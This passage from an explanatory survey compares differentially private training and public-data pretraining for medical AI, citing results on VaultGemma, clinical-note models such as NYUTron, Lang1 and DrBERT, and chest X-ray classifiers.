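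Sinha and colleagues prompted the model with 50-token openings from about a million training passages and detected no memorization, though they did detect some in every earlier Gemma model. But the privacy guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens, and they counted repeated copies as separate passages. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a person whose details appear on dozens of web pages, as it would be for a patient with dozens of notes.

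Private training made the model less capable. On easy school science questions it scored 51.8%, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and 51.1% for the largest GPT-2, from 2019. On trivia questions it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2. Gemma 3 also had newer training data and methods, so privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training.

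Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested the factual accuracy of these models. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and used a second language model to check what share of the claims the real articles supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. It was 39.1% for GPT-2, even though the real articles were written after GPT-2's training ended and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

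Private fine-tuning did less harm when it started from a publicly pretrained model. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on new Wikipedia articles. At epsilon 8, 53.5% of its claims about science topics were correct, compared with 56.1% without privacy and 52.1% before fine-tuning. For AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was pretrained, the figures were 31.6%, 37.7% and 32.9%. Private fine-tuning preserved facts from the original pretraining despite the noise, but it apparently taught the model nothing about the new products.

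In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, each repeated a set number of times. When noise was added in training, the pretrained version learned facts after fewer repetitions than a version that started from random weights. At epsilon 13 or lower, neither learned any fact, even with 60 repetitions in each of 15 passes through the data. The training set had only a few hundred sentences, so the noise was unusually damaging. But the result fits the definition of differential privacy, since a model that barely changes when one record is removed can't have learned much that only that record contains. Private training on hospital records is therefore likely to lose information about rare conditions first.

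The errors are also easy to miss. Developers often check private language models using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. Ramesh and colleagues' privately fine-tuned models often did better than the ordinary one on perplexity while making more false statements. Developers of a private model that summarises charts would have to check its factual accuracy directly.

### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

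Mokhtari and colleagues, who include two of the three critics, responded to the complaint about benchmarks by testing private training on medical images. They used CheXpert and EyePACS, which has about 35,000 training photographs of retinas graded for diabetic eye disease. In one comparison, they trained the same network from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the AUROC.

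| Dataset and start | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, random weights | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.873 |
| CheXpert, ImageNet weights | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| EyePACS, random weights | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.620 |
| EyePACS, ImageNet weights | 0.693 | 0.808 | 0.836 |

CheXpert shows the same pattern as the sentence-writing task, but weaker. The public start added 0.003 without privacy and 0.039 at epsilon 8. On EyePACS it added more than 0.2 in both cases, so most of the gain there was unrelated to privacy. EyePACS is much smaller, and a network trained from scratch does badly on it even without privacy. The best published model without privacy reaches 0.951, well above all of these networks.

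A public start did not always give better results. Mokhtari and colleagues also tried a network whose first layers apply fixed mathematical filters, which need no training data. After tuning, it scored 0.822 on CheXpert at epsilon 3, about the same as the best network pretrained on billions of web images. The networks with public starts outperformed it at higher epsilon. Without any medical training, the largest web-trained model scored 0.59 on CheXpert and 0.51 on EyePACS, which supports the critics' point that models learn little about these medical images directly from web images.

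Techniques that had greatly improved private training on CIFAR-10, such as using several altered copies of each image, gave mixed results on the medical datasets. Altered copies generally helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS.

The best evidence against the critics comes from Leonard Berrada's group at Google DeepMind, which pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Its private models scored 0.863 on CheXpert at epsilon 1 and 0.892 at epsilon 8, compared with 0.937 for the best model without privacy. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can carry over to medicine. But they note that the group did not train a private model from scratch, so nobody can tell how much public pretraining contributed to the scores. Mokhtari and colleagues' models, which used no public data, scored well below these, though they also differed in design.

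### Clinical notes

Results on clinical text are worse. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained models to read MIMIC-III discharge summaries and assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. All their models started from the public weights of Llama 3.2, and the final ones had a billion parameters. They trained on 44,778 notes and measured performance with F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of true codes found, and has a maximum of 1.

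The model scored 0.52 without differential privacy, but with DP-SGD it scored 0.26 at epsilon 2 and 0.30 at epsilon 6. The best private result was 0.33, at epsilon 6, from a method that used larger private models to train the small one. At that setting, the model got 22% of its yes-or-no decisions about codes wrong, compared with 10% without privacy.

A public start was therefore not enough to make private training work well on this task, as it had been for sentence writing. One likely reason is that each note has only a few of the 50 codes, so there are few useful examples per code, while the noise stays the same size. The notes are also full of hospital shorthand that web text rarely contains. Dufour and Duncan cut each summary to its first 512 tokens, which probably lowered every score but can't explain the gap between the private models and the ordinary one, since all of them read the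 same shortened text. They did not train a model from scratch, so the benefit of the public start is unknown.

They also tested whether an attack could tell which notes had been in the training data. It scored an AUROC of 0.57 against the ordinary model and about 0.50 against the private models at every epsilon. On this evidence, private training at epsilon 2 halved the model's usefulness to prevent a small leak. But the attack was fairly simple, and it measured only the average over all notes. It also compared training notes with notes from other admissions, some of which may have belonged to the same patients. The privacy guarantee appears to cover a single note, so epsilon 6 becomes 18 for a patient admitted three times.

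Cummings and colleagues observe that a fair comparison is sometimes unavailable because the law or the data holder would never allow the analysis without privacy protection. An outside clinic may have to choose between a private model that scores 0.33 and a model that was not trained on the hospital's notes. Dufour and Duncan did not include the second kind of model in their comparison, so their results don't show whether the private model would be worth having.

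## Public text in place of hospital notes

Dufour and Duncan needed privacy noise because their models learned from hospital notes. A developer can instead pretrain on public medical text, such as research papers and drug leaflets, and use notes only for fine-tuning, or not at all. Models built this way have nearly matched hospital-trained models at extracting facts from text, and have sometimes beaten them, but they have usually trailed by more at predicting patient outcomes.

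### What public medical text contains

*DrBERT* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2023) describes NACHOS, a French collection of about 1.09 billion words from 24 sources. Nearly three-fifths of the words come from HAL, an open archive of French research. A tenth come from the national health authority, which publishes treatment guidelines, and another 11% come from drug leaflets and the public drug database. The rest includes medical websites, university courses and a small number of anonymised case reports.

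Other languages have more public medical text. The English model PubMedBERT was trained on 3.1 billion words from PubMed, the main index of medical research. For German, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) used 7.3 million medical documents, or about 9.5 billion tokens, filtered from a general web collection.

Most public medical text is about diseases and drugs in general. Case reports are the closest thing to hospital records, but doctors tend to publish unusual cases and polish their accounts.

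### What hospital notes add

Doctors write notes quickly, for colleagues who already know the abbreviations. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) quotes a report with the phrase "no evidence of evidence of fracture" and points to abbreviations, such as CTA (a scan of the blood vessels), that doctors never spell out in the notes. Journal articles on the same subjects are fluent and edited.

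Clinical notes and web text differ enough to affect tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Lehman and colleagues built one tokenizer from MIMIC notes and compared it with one built from web text. On the same notes, the web tokenizer used about 12% more tokens than the clinical one. The two vocabularies were the same size but overlapped by only about 65%.

Knowing medicine and reading notes are also partly separate skills. Lehman and colleagues compared PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on research papers, with GatorTron, a model about an eighth of the size trained mostly on University of Florida notes. GatorTron scored 10 points lower on questions from the US medical licensing exam but answered questions about radiology reports better, with an F1 of 0.759 against PubMedGPT's 0.698.

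A patient's admission note, daily notes and discharge summary also show what doctors knew at each point in an illness, often before the outcome was clear, while a paper gives the outcome. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses this sequence to create training data, with questions drawn from earlier notes and answers from later ones.

Much of what notes add is of little use, though. The same paper lists autofilled text, templates and repeated passages among the content that may be of little help in predicting a patient's future.

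Some of what a model learns from hospital notes is specific to the hospital. In the NYUTron study, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on notes from either a Manhattan or a Brooklyn hospital and tested them at both. Fine-tuning on the test hospital's own notes always gave better forecasts, even though both hospitals belong to the same system. Accuracy was also second-lowest in July, when new doctors start. The researchers suspect that these doctors write differently, but say they need more years of data to check.

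### DrBERT and ChuBERT

Labrak and colleagues ran one of the cleanest comparisons of public and hospital text, although the models are now old and very small. They pretrained DrBERT on 4 GB of public text from NACHOS and ChuBERT on 4 GB of text from 1.7 million de-identified reports at Nantes University Hospital in France. Emergency medicine was the largest named specialty in the hospital reports. The researchers gave both models the same design, with 110 million weights, and trained them from scratch for 80,000 updates. They also trained a second DrBERT on all 7.4 GB of NACHOS.

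They then fine-tuned every model in the same way on 11 tasks and averaged four runs. The table gives the F1 score, out of 100, for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Source of the test text | DrBERT, 4 GB public | ChuBERT, 4 GB hospital | DrBERT, 7.4 GB public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract heart-failure details | Nantes reports | 45.93 | 49.01 | 48.22 |
| Detect acute heart failure | Nantes reports | 79.87 | 81.56 | 81.25 |
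| Mark social facts, such as housing or smoking | Nantes notes | 91.77 | 92.23 | 91.04 |
| Classify sentences by social facts | Nantes notes | 88.57 | 92.17 | 92.24 |
| Extract medical entities | Drug documents | 91.66 | 88.15 | 92.09 |
| Extract medical entities | Research literature | 78.18 | 74.94 | 77.88 |
| Label parts of speech | Published clinical text | 88.76 | 87.71 | 89.75 |

The hospital model outperformed the public model at equal size on all four tasks built from Nantes notes, and the public model did better on the three built from published documents. On the other four tasks, the models were nearly level or the result depended on the scoring method. Whether private or public text seems better therefore depends on whether the models are tested on hospital reports or drug documents.

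Both models probably had an unfair advantage on tests drawn from the same sources as their training text. NACHOS includes 72,031 words from the collection that supplied the drug-document and research-literature tests, so DrBERT may have trained on some of the test passages, though without the answers. ChuBERT's reports came from the same hospital as the heart-failure tests, and perhaps from some of the same patients.

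On heart-failure details, more training data closed most of the gap between DrBERT, trained on public medical text, and ChuBERT, trained on 4 GB of hospital text. ChuBERT led by 3.08 points when DrBERT also had 4 GB, and by 0.79 when DrBERT had 7.4 GB. A model trained on 4 GB of general French web text scored 42.66, which was 6.35 points below ChuBERT. DrBERT made up about half of that difference with 4 GB and almost nine-tenths with 7.4 GB.

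These differences are small enough to need caution. The heart-failure extraction test has only 703 sentences, and its score averages 46 kinds of detail equally, so a rare kind counts as much as a common one. The heart-failure detection test has 328 reports, so a lead of 1.69 points amounts to five or six reports. The model trained on general web text scored 81.41 on the detection test, almost the same as ChuBERT.

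Labrak and colleagues also continued the pretraining of existing models on public French text. After further pretraining on the 4 GB version of NACHOS, the English model PubMedBERT scored 48.72 on heart-failure details and 81.40 on detecting heart failure. Both scores were within 0.3 points of ChuBERT's, though PubMedBERT's pretraining used no patient records. This may have worked because medical terms are similar in English and French.

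The same step failed with CamemBERT, a general French model, whose score on heart-failure details fell to 16.08, probably because of a problem with the training run. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a later model, CamemBERT-bio, which was made by continuing CamemBERT's pretraining on a smaller medical corpus and got competitive results with a fraction of the computation.

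A hospital can also combine its notes with public text for its own use. With 4 GB of public text added, ChuBERT's score on drug documents rose from 88.15 to 90.52, while its score on heart-failure details stayed about the same, at 49.14.

Labrak and colleagues caution that each model had its own tokenizer, built from its own corpus, and that they did not test how much this affected the scores. They add that a larger and more varied set of hospital reports might have helped ChuBERT on the private tasks. Anyone can download DrBERT and NACHOS.

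### Small clinical models against larger general ones

Lehman and colleagues asked whether a hospital could simply use a bigger general model. They compared 12 models with between 220 million and 175 billion parameters on three tasks drawn from MIMIC notes. The models had to decide whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note, answer questions about radiology reports, and find sentences in discharge summaries that call for follow-up.

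Two of the models are versions of Clinical-T5, which PhysioNet releases only to credentialed users. They were trained from scratch on MIMIC notes. T5, their general counterpart, has the same architecture but was trained on web text.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Statements (accuracy) | Radiology questions (F1) | Follow-up (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | Web | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
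| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | MIMIC notes | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | Web | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | MIMIC notes | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | Web | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Research papers | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.666 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Research papers and MIMIC notes | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |

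Training on clinical text helped about as much as making the model three to four times larger. Clinical-T5-Base did slightly better than T5-Large, and Clinical-T5-Large matched or slightly beat T5-XL. The clinical models did this well despite training on the same notes more than 15 times, because MIMIC has only about 2 billion tokens. Repeating text this way usually produces a worse model than training on fresh text.

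BioClinRoBERTa was the strongest model on most measures, and only about 3% of its pretraining tokens came from patient notes, with the rest from research papers. It differs from the T5 models in design as well as data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that adding a modest amount of hospital text to a large amount of public text can produce a strong model.

All three tasks use MIMIC text, and every clinical model had trained on MIMIC notes. The results therefore show how well these models work at the Boston hospital, and the clinical models' advantage might be smaller elsewhere. Their advantage was largest when only 5% or 10% of the labelled examples were available, and it shrank as the researchers added more.

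A small model can eventually save more computation than its training used. Lehman and colleagues estimated computation by counting arithmetic operations, about 6 per weight for each token in training and about 2 per weight for each token when the finished model runs. Pretraining Clinical-T5-Large, which has 0.77 billion weights, on 38 billion tokens takes 6 × 0.77 billion × 38 billion operations. T5-XL is free to download, but it has 3 billion weights and so needs 2 × (3 − 0.77) billion more operations for every token it processes. Dividing the first number by the second shows that the smaller model makes up for its pretraining after about 40 billion tokens. A large system such as University of Florida Health, which records some 15 billion tokens a year, would reach that total in about two and a half years even if it used the model for only one task.

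GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, did poorly when given instructions and examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. It scored 0.805 on the statements, 0.619 on radiology questions and 0.146 on follow-up sentences. It beat the small clinical models only on radiology questions, and only when those models were trained on 49 labelled questions. The low follow-up score was partly due to the dataset, which splits summaries into fragments, such as a bare heading, and uses vague categories.

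GPT-3 dates from 2020, and general models have improved greatly since. The T5 comparison is the lasting result because its models had the same architecture and size and differed in the kind of text they were trained on.

### Reading a note and forecasting from it

Jiang and colleagues' NYUTron study shows how much the value of public text can change with the task, even for the same models. They compared NYUTron with four other models: one pretrained on books and Wikipedia, one that added PubMed papers, one that added both PubMed papers and University of Florida notes, and one with no pretraining.

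With all the labelled notes, NYUTron predicted readmission with an AUROC of 79.87 on a scale of 100. The model whose pretraining included the Florida notes scored essentially the same, at 80.14. The two models pretrained without clinical notes scored 2.37 to 3.23 points lower than NYUTron, about the same as the model with no pretraining. Pretraining on books, Wikipedia and research papers therefore added almost nothing to readmission prediction, while notes from a hospital system in another state worked as well as NYU's own.

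The researchers then used the same models to mark clinical concepts in notes from a public competition. NYUTron scored 36.83 F1 points higher than the model with no pretraining, but only 2.06 to 3.73 points higher than the models pretrained on public text. Pretraining on public text therefore achieved about 90% to 94% of NYUTron's gain. Pretraining of any kind helped more here than it did for readmission because the competition set has far fewer labelled examples.

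A plausible explanation is that drugs, tests and diseases have much the same names in papers as in notes. But signs that a patient will soon return to the hospital, such as how a nurse describes the family's plans, may seldom appear in published text. The study did not test this explanation directly.

Clinical notes from elsewhere can also substitute for local ones. Jiang and colleagues took NYUTron, which was pretrained on NYU notes, and fine-tuned it on MIMIC-III readmissions. It scored 67.04, compared with 63.24 for Bio_ClinicalBERT, a model of the same size and design that was pretrained on MIMIC notes. NYU's collection was about eight times as large, at 4.1 billion words, and its size apparently mattered more than using notes from the same hospital.

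### Lang1 and its general rivals

Lang1 is the successor to NYUTron and a much larger test of hospital text. Jiang and colleagues (November 2025) drew its pretraining text equally from 80 billion tokens of NYU notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned the models on five tasks and tested them on patients from 2024, after the period covered by the pretraining notes.

They report that the one-billion-parameter version beat fine-tuned general models by 3.64 to 6.75 AUROC points. One rival was Llama 3.2, with about the same number of parameters, and the other was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning. The paper also gives rounded scores for each task against the smaller rival:

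| Task | Lang1 | Llama 3.2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 77 | 72 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 96 | 95 | 1 |
| Length of stay | 77 | 73 | 4 |
| Burden of chronic illness | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| Insurance denial | 87 | 85 | 2 |

The two sets of figures disagree, since the table shows a lead below 3.64 on three of the five tasks. Lang1 leads on every task in both, but a hospital deciding whether to pretrain its own model should probably expect the smaller gains on some tasks. Fine-tuning one model on all five tasks at once widened the lead to between 9 and 16 points, because Lang1 kept its scores while Llama 3.2's fell.

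Without fine-tuning, the best general model scored 94.2 on predicting deaths in hospital, only 1.66 points behind fine-tuned Lang1. On predicting insurance denials, the best model without fine-tuning was 23.66 points behind. Public text contains a great deal of doctors' writing about what makes patients likely to die, but little about why a particular insurer refuses a claim.

Public pretraining still helped on readmission. A copy of Lang1 with no pretraining scored 7.03 points below the full model after the same fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 closed roughly a third of that gap.

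Several things besides the data could explain part of Lang1's lead:

- The researchers could not fit full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter rival into memory. They froze its weights and trained small added matrices, while every weight in Lang1 could change.
- They cut each note to 512 tokens for fine-tuning, which takes away the larger models' ability to use a long record.
- GPT-4o does not reveal its probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers. Patients with risks of 3% and 8% would often both get ten answers of "no" and tie, which makes the model look worse at ranking.
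- They chose each model's fine-tuning settings from five short trials, which may have suited some models better than others.
- Lang1 and Llama 3.2 have different designs and training recipes as well as different data.

The test at NYU also favoured the NYU model, so the results on MIMIC-III patients in Boston are more useful to outsiders. The table gives the AUROC on the Boston patients after fine-tuning on labelled notes from Boston and after fine-tuning on labelled notes from NYU.

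| Test on Boston patients | Boston labels: Lang1 | Boston labels: Llama 3.2 | NYU labels: Lang1 | NYU labels: Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 67.7 | 58.3 | 66.4 | 60.8 |
| Death in hospital | 85.5 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 83.1 |
| Length of stay | 64.8 | 55.2 | 65.2 | 61.6 |

With Boston's labels, Lang1 led Llama 3.2 by 8 to 10 points. With NYU's labels, the lead fell to 5.6 points on readmission and 3.6 on length of stay, and on deaths it was well within the margin of error. NYU had 362,259 labelled readmission notes and Boston had 42,180. When the researchers cut NYU's set to Boston's size, Llama 3.2 did about equally well with either set. A general model can therefore make up for some of its missing pretraining with more labelled examples, even from another city.

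Lang1's size gave it little advantage on this test. NYUTron, with about a tenth as many parameters, had scored 67.04 on the same Boston readmission data, although the two studies split the data differently.

A hospital that fine-tunes Llama 3.2 on its own notes can't release the fine-tuned model without risking patient privacy. It can avoid this risk by letting each recipient fine-tune the public model on its own patients' notes, or by using a general model without fine-tuning.

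### What NYU has released

Outsiders can't easily use NYU's models instead. Jiang and colleagues promise to release the code for Lang1 and plan a secure service where trusted researchers can submit models for testing on NYU patient data, but their availability statements do not offer the weights.

NYUTron is available to members of NYU Langone's Consortium for Operational Medical AI, which is open to non-profit hospitals and academic medical centres at $100,000 a year for three years. The consortium's page says that GPT-4 alone could not match NYUTron on the five tasks, but the page cites only internal studies, and the consortium is recruiting members. Anyone can download the project's code and a set of synthetic data, according to NYU Langone's data catalogue.

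The high price and limited access matter because NYUTron was trained on notes that still identified patients. BERT-style models like it have leaked little in published attacks, but a hospital would need to trust every member that holds a copy. A small clinic can realistically choose only between a public model and a general one.

### General models in 2026

The general models that Lang1 beat are now old, and newer ones answer questions about a patient's record much better. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested models on series of linked questions about discharge summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.28% of the individual questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.91%. Models still had trouble getting every question in a series right.

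MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma model, scored lower on this test than plain Gemma at both sizes tried. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 62.08% and Gemma scored 66.69%. Qwen3, a general model of the same size from Alibaba, scored 88.84%, so the choice of general model mattered far more than the medical training.

Open models that a hospital can run on its own machines have also done well in Finnish, a language with little medical text online. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. Among the DeepSeek models adapted from smaller ones, the best reported figure was 94.8%, at 70 billion parameters, while the 7-billion version scored 50.4%. Llama 3.1, at 70 billion parameters, did significantly better than Gemma and MedGemma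 at 27 billion.

Public medical text can still improve smaller general models. Doll and colleagues continued the pretraining of eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on their German web text. They then blended each model's weights with the original's so it would still follow instructions. The adapted models came closer to the accuracy of the next larger general model, and the bigger ones closed more of that gap, but accuracy still depended mainly on model size.

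The models picked up medical style faster than medical knowledge. A second language model compared their free-text answers with those of the original models. The rate at which it chose the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on exam questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. The difference is based on six models and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), but separate scores support it, since clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factual accuracy kept improving. A developer who judged the public text by how good the answers sounded would stop training too soon. None of these tests used hospital notes.

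General models are worse at judging and predicting than at finding information. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on artificial patient records, and none came near a perfect score on any of its four tasks. The models were better at finding evidence in a chart than at diagnosing or summarising. The top four models scored within 0.06 of one another on diagnosis.

*Future Querying* (2026) tested how well models forecast later events in MIMIC intensive care notes. Four leading general models consistently scored highest. Two medical models, BioMistral and a version of MedGemma, did worse than their general counterparts, although BioMistral was compared with a newer and larger model than the one it was built from. Another language model graded the answers, so the scores are better for ranking models than for estimating how often any of them is right.

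Training on clinical text still seems to help, at least sometimes, for small models that turn a record into numbers for another program to use. *LLM4EHR* (2026) combines written summaries of records with measurements taken over time, and two clinical models, BioClinical ModernBERT and Clinical-Longformer, consistently gave it better results than the general models they were based on. But in *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), BioClinical ModernBERT had an AUROC of 0.888, and Google's small general model EmbeddingGemma had 0.890.

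Most of these newer results concern medical versions of general models, and unlike Lang1, MedGemma and BioMistral were not pretrained on a whole health system's archive. The results show that the usual kind of medical training no longer gives a reliable advantage on questions about records. It is still unknown whether Lang1 would keep its lead in predicting readmissions and insurance denials over a current general model fine-tuned on the same notes. Hospital text was most useful for these predictions, which are also where a general model has the most to gain from local labels. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* reports that fine-tuning on questions drawn from the notes improved predictions on MIMIC-III, without anyone having to choose which notes or phrases mattered.

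## Public images in place of hospital images

Developers of image models can pretrain on everyday photographs, billions of which are available on the web, or on medical images that hospitals have already released. Everyday photographs expose no patients, but they don't show tumours or collapsed lungs. A hospital that starts from a model pretrained on photographs may lose almost no accuracy if it has plenty of labelled images of its own, but it can lose a great deal if it has few or must add noise during training to protect privacy.

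### What carries over from photographs

The traditional starting point is to train a network on ImageNet to sort labelled photographs into 1,000 categories. Meta's newer models learned without labels, DINOv2 from 142 million images and DINOv3 from about 1.7 billion. DINOv2's training program cuts several crops from each picture. One copy of the network receives the large crops, and a second copy receives small crops and versions with patches hidden. The program adjusts the second copy to match the first copy's output. The trained network responds to edges, textures and outlines, which medical images also have.

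Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025), in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, compared three versions of a network with 1.1 billion weights on tissue slides. The first had random weights, the second had DINOv2's weights, which were learned from photographs, and the third had DINOv2's weights after further training on 12,000 public slides. They froze each version and trained small models on its output for tasks such as classifying breast tumours. The average of 13 scores, each with a maximum of 1, was 0.493 for the first version, 0.674 for the second and 0.763 for the third, so photographs alone supplied about two-thirds of the improvement.

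The average combines very different results from individual tasks. On one set of bowel tissue images, the photograph version scored 0.855 and the slide version scored 0.815. On a breast cancer test with 399 whole slides, the photograph version scored 0.500, no better than guessing, and the slide version scored 0.869.

Pretraining on photographs helps least with thin or subtle structures on chest X-rays. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed RAD-DINO, a Microsoft model that starts from DINOv2's weights and continues pretraining on chest X-rays. They compared it with CLIP, trained on 400 million web images and their captions, and BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million figures and captions from medical papers. They again froze the models and trained a simple classifier on top. The table gives the area under the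 precision-recall curve (AUPRC), out of 100, which penalises false alarms more heavily than AUROC when a finding is rare.

| Finding | CLIP (web images) | BiomedCLIP (figures in papers) | RAD-DINO (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60.0 | 68.4 | 71.0 |
| Collapsed lung | 43.6 | 60.4 | 80.1 |
| Chest tube | 29.6 | 46.4 | 90.8 |

RAD-DINO used higher-resolution images than the web-trained models, which helps with tubes, but a low-resolution version still beat those models on the dataset behind the last two rows of the table. Figures in papers are the image equivalent of public medical text, but only 222,000 of the 15 million figures contained X-rays.

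A model with frozen weights can't learn what was missing from its pretraining. A hospital can close much of that gap by fine-tuning all the weights on its own images, unless the noise added for privacy interferes.

### Five starting points for a chest X-ray classifier

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested this on 591,884 chest X-rays. They took a single network design with 49.5 million weights and gave it five starting points:

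- random weights
- ImageNet photographs, with labels
- DINOv3's web photographs, without labels
- 153,255 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray collection in the MIMIC family, with labels
- the same X-rays and labels, with differentially private training

They fine-tuned each version separately on each of five X-ray collections from four countries to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, partial lung collapse, pneumonia and X-rays with no finding. They did this once without privacy protection and once at each of four privacy budgets, with epsilon at most 1, 3, 6 or 9. The table gives the AUROC, out of 100, averaged over the findings and the five collections.

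| Starting point | No privacy | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 1, at a hospital left out of training | Epsilon 1, lowest-scoring patient group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet | 84.6 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| DINOv3 | 85.7 | 73.2 | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, private pretraining | 84.4 | 77.2 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, ordinary pretraining | 87.1 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 78.2 |

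Without privacy, the ordinary MIMIC-CXR start beat ImageNet by 2.6 points and DINOv3 by 1.4 points. At epsilon 1, it beat them by 15.3 and 8.8 points. Some differences in the table look 0.1 larger or smaller because of rounding. Models that started from random weights did little better than guessing at every privacy budget.

Starting from MIMIC-CXR gave the best result in 24 of the 25 combinations of collection and privacy setting. The exception was UKA-CXR, from a German university hospital, without privacy, where it tied with DINOv3 at 88.8. Its lead varied widely between collections.

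| Collection | Training X-rays | Lead over ImageNet, no privacy | Lead over ImageNet, epsilon 1 | Lead over DINOv3, no privacy | Lead over DINOv3, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 12,000 | 5.8 | 31.1 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 77,870 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 79,697 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| CheXpert (US) | 115,458 | 1.7 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
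| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 137,902 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

### Why noise and small datasets widen the gap

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to an update whether or not it is useful. A network pretrained on photographs needs many updates in roughly the same direction before it can recognise fluid around a lung, and noise distorts each one. A network that has already learned this from other X-rays needs only small corrections, so it loses less when noise obscures some of them.

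The scores on VinDr-CXR fit this explanation. The model pretrained on ImageNet scored 59.4 at epsilon 1, 69.7 at epsilon 3, 76.4 at epsilon 9 and 88.5 without privacy. The model pretrained on MIMIC-CXR scored 90.5, 91.0, 91.2 and 94.3. Going from epsilon 1 to no privacy raised the ImageNet model's score by 29.1 points and the MIMIC-CXR model's by 3.8.

Small datasets make the problem worse because the error that privacy adds shrinks roughly with the square of the number of records. By that rule, the error would be about 130 times as large with VinDr-CXR's 12,000 X-rays as with UKA-CXR's 137,902. Real training follows the rule only loosely. At epsilon 1, the lead over ImageNet was larger on VinDr-CXR than on UKA-CXR, but only by a factor of about three.

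Starting from MIMIC-CXR also took less training than starting from ImageNet. At epsilon 1, the model reached its best score after an average of 18.6 passes through the data, compared with 39.4 when it started from ImageNet. On VinDr-CXR, the MIMIC-CXR version had used an epsilon of only 0.2 when it reached its best score. A hospital couldn't claim an epsilon of 0.2, though, because the researchers chose the best pass after the whole run had finished, so the epsilon for the whole run applies.

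Some of the lead from pretraining on MIMIC-CXR comes from its labels and final layer rather than the kind of image. The labels covered exactly the five findings in the test, and the model kept the final layer that turns image features into those five answers. The models pretrained on photographs began with a new, untrained final layer. In seven of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after the first pass through the training data, and all seven had started from MIMIC-CXR. The lead would probably be smaller for a disease that the pretraining labels leave out.

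When training with privacy protection, the researchers also used half the learning rate (the size of each training step) for the two MIMIC-CXR starting points, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of the starting point. They ran each combination once, so their error margins reflect the choice of test images but not the variation between training runs.

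The paper's main result is that the kind of image matters more than the training method. Changing from ImageNet to MIMIC-CXR raised the AUROC 2.4 to 3.7 times as much as changing from ImageNet to DINOv3 under privacy constraints, and 2.2 times as much without them. But DINOv3 differs from ImageNet in the number of photographs as well as the method. The researchers could not test training on chest X-rays without labels because no public model of this design had been trained that way.

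Models pretrained on photographs can also do better than the averages above suggest. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, so training fewer parameters adds less noise in total. The researchers tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small added matrices, on VinDr-CXR and CheXpert at epsilon 1 and 6. It raised scores by an average of 10.0 points for models pretrained on ImageNet and 2.6 points for those pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. The best ImageNet model still scored 1.2 to 14.8 points below the MIMIC-CXR model with ordinary fine-tuning. A hospital that has only ImageNet weights should therefore expect a smaller drop than 15.3 points if it uses LoRA, though the drop might still be large.

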